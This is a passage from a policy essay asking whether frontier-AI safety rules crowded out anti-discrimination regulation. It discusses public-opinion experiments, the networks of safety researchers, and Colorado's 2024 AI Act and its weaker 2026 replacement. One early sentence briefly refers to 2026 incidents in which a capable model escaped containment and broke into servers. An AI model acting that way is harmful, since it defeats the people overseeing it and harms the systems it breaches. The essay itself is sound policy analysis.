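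Dobbe expected certification to make matters worse by protecting companies' secrecy and market power. He compared it to an American food scandal that killed nine people, in which the Peanut Corporation of America had a certification system but retested contaminated peanuts until the results came back negative. The comparison is harsh, but a company that chooses its own tests and thresholds faces a similar temptation. Outside researchers also gave companies' safety frameworks low scores in 2025, which lends some support to his worry about empty claims.

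This criticism is the most useful of the three because it would still apply if every catastrophic risk were real. But Dobbe goes too far when he writes that the risks of complex models have nothing to do with their capabilities. A model that can't find software flaws can't break into another company's servers, however careless its testers are. The incidents of 2026 required both a capable model and a failure to contain it.

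### The case for separate rules

The July 2023 white paper presented its proposals as an addition to rules about particular uses of AI. The two do not conflict legally. A bank, for example, can be subject to one law on how much capital it must hold and another against discrimination in lending, and neither makes the other unnecessary.

Supporters also argue that frontier rules are unusually practical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that only a few firms build these systems, so governments can monitor them without hiring large numbers of new officials. It also predicts that society will be least prepared for whatever appears at the frontier.

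In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* answered that, by a basic principle of risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The principle justifies spending something to prevent unlikely catastrophes, but it doesn't determine how much, and it gives no reason to spend less on preventing bias in hiring tools.

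AI ethics can also cover future systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends thinking about the effects of frontier systems in advance, as long as people are humble about their predictions and stay within what they can reasonably understand now. On this view, AI ethics should include work on the strongest models rather than compete with it for attention.

Frontier rules could displace ethics rules even if the two are compatible on paper, because they may compete for policymakers' time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends making frontier governance the "primary focus" of AI policy in the short term. A government that followed this advice would have less time for other AI policy, including laws against discrimination, even if it sincerely supported them.

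### What happened to public concern

Displacement could mean that the public worried less about present harms, that officials worked on them less, or that legislatures passed fewer or weaker laws against them. Of these three effects, researchers have tested the one on the public most directly. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total.

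In each experiment, some participants read five news headlines with short opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

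| Experiment | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on views of existential risks | Effect on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points out of 5 | AI seemed more capable of causing them, by 0.18 points out of 5 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Capability not measured in the same way | Impact seemed smaller, by 0.42 points out of 10; likelihood seemed greater, by 0.36, but not reliably |
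| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them, by 0.25 points out of 5 | No reliable change in capability, likelihood or impact |

The headlines therefore had their intended effect but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the June experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and considered AI more capable of causing them.

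Only the 0.42-point fall in May favours the critics. Relative to the length of the scale, it was nearly as large as the main effect. But when researchers test many hypotheses, some results look significant by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

These experiments are good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individual opinion, but much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a committee that spends a week on biological weapons can't spend that week on facial recognition. The study also measured reactions to only a few headlines about existential risk, not to the word "frontier" or to years of news coverage.

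*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post also suggests more broadly that worrying about one danger from AI tends to make people take other dangers seriously. This is plausible and fits the February result, but a claim about legislation needs different evidence.

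Other research has also found that present harms matter more to most people. Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and colleagues reported in November 2025 that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public mobilisation, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. If politicians had followed public opinion, they would probably have dealt with these harms first, so public indifference is a poor explanation for weak ethics rules.

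### Networks and official agendas

Officials get much of their advice from a few specialists, so it matters who those specialists are. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who described AI safety as a community with shared methods, a shared concern about long-term and catastrophic risks, and overlapping sources of funding. Much of the field developed outside universities. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that the field's leaders have growing influence on policymakers, but adds that nobody has settled which research belongs to the field.

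Dobbe pointed to 2023 Politico reporting on policy fellows in the American and British governments who promoted an agenda about existential risk. Billionaires backed them, most of whom were associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In Britain, several people also moved from AI companies or the group that wrote the July white paper into the government's new testing body.

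Such a network plausibly explains how frontier AI reached official agendas so quickly. A close-knit group with money, trained staff and a clear proposal can achieve more than a larger group that lacks them. Co-authorship data suggest that safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately, so an official could easily consult one group and hear little from the other.

The network studies can't show that officials would otherwise have done more about discrimination. Money for a fellow who works on biological weapons doesn't necessarily come from a civil rights budget. To establish displacement, researchers would need to find posts, inquiries or draft rules that officials dropped in favour of frontier AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order is a counterexample, since it covered both agendas.

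According to *Whose Safety?*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in a second wave of eugenics, through a set of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. This history may help explain whose interests the field has tended to overlook, but finding out whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon requires testing.

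Official agendas narrowed most clearly in the frontier texts. The White House commitments of 2023 mentioned bias, but neither the Seoul commitments nor the published extracts of the 2026 accord did. Defining frontier risk around weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control may have made bias seem outside the scope of these texts, though governments had also changed.

### Colorado passes a law about uses

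Laws are the most important evidence, and the best American example is from Colorado. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI systems. It covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or insure, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Developers and organisations using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

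The date does not fit the displacement theory well. Colorado passed the act ten months after the July white paper and six months after Bletchley, when frontier AI was already receiving much official attention. The European Union also completed its AI Act that year, with long sections on both the uses of AI and the models themselves.

Polis had doubts about Colorado's law when he signed it and asked for revisions before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Legislators tried to revise it for two years and postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had meanwhile confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the original law that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

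On 1 May, senators introduced SB 26-189 to replace the 2024 act, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The 2024 act never took effect. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although in May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

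### What the replacement removed

The new law still regulates how automated tools are used. It covers tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. But it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies also no longer have to carry out impact assessments, which would have examined a system for discrimination, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

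Suppose a Colorado employer uses a program that tends to rank older job applicants lower. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to look for this pattern and manage the risk. Under the 2026 law, the employer must tell applicants that it uses the program. If the program contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the program's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong information and to have a person reconsider the decision.

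These rights are similar to ones in the 2024 act. They are useful for correcting errors such as wrong employment dates, but they work badly against a biased pattern, because one rejected applicant can't see how the program ranked everyone else. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also excludes predictions and scores from the right to correct data, and it requires employers to offer human review only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

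Enforcement is also fairly gentle, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the act explains how to divide fault between a tool's developer and the organisation that used it. However, Colorado has removed the requirement to look for discrimination in advance.

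### Other explanations for weaker rules

Colorado had no frontier AI law, so its legislators did not replace one kind of regulation with the other. Goodwin attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which it also sees in the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and in the European delay. Lowenstein Sandler mentions significant criticism from industry. Neither law firm mentions a wish to focus on the most capable models.

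The federal pressure also came partly from opposition to the AI ethics agenda itself. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws used Colorado's as an example, on the ground that banning algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. An administration that objects to discrimination rules in principle would oppose them whether or not the idea of frontier AI drew attention away from them. Governor Polis signed both Colorado laws, so a change of governor can't explain what happened there, but the change of president made the first law harder to defend.

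In the same session, legislators indefinitely postponed three privacy bills that would have limited police access to identifying data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026). One covered location histories from automated number-plate readers. The summary does not indicate that frontier models had anything to do with the bills' failure, and number-plate readers were politically disputed long before anyone regulated frontier AI.

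Industry opposition weakened frontier laws too, as in California, but that opposition was narrower. A frontier law covers a handful of developers, whereas a law like Colorado's affects employers, landlords, banks, insurers and hospitals. Each has some reason to object to the paperwork, and many have more influence in a state capitol than an AI company does. This could explain why frontier laws advanced while Colorado's was scaled back, even if no legislator ever saw the two kinds of law as alternatives.

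Legislators and regulators in two other states addressed both frontier safety and discrimination, which also counts against a direct trade-off between them. California's rules on discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after Newsom signed the state's frontier law. Illinois's law on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026, the same year the state adopted its own frontier law.

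The companies' behaviour gives the critics somewhat better evidence. xAI signed only the safety chapter of Europe's code for general-purpose models, then challenged Colorado's anti-discrimination law in court. These choices fit the suspicion that some developers find duties about rare catastrophes easier to accept than duties about everyday decisions. But one company's choices don't prove a strategy, and xAI may have had separate legal reasons for each.

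The two kinds of law also leave a gap, because neither Colorado's 2026 law nor California's frontier law requires the developer of a general model to test it for bias, however many employers rely on it. If an employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot, Colorado's law probably applies to the employer, but the chatbot's developer has duties only if it marketed, configured or contracted the product for such decisions. California's law applies to the largest developers but covers only catastrophic risk.
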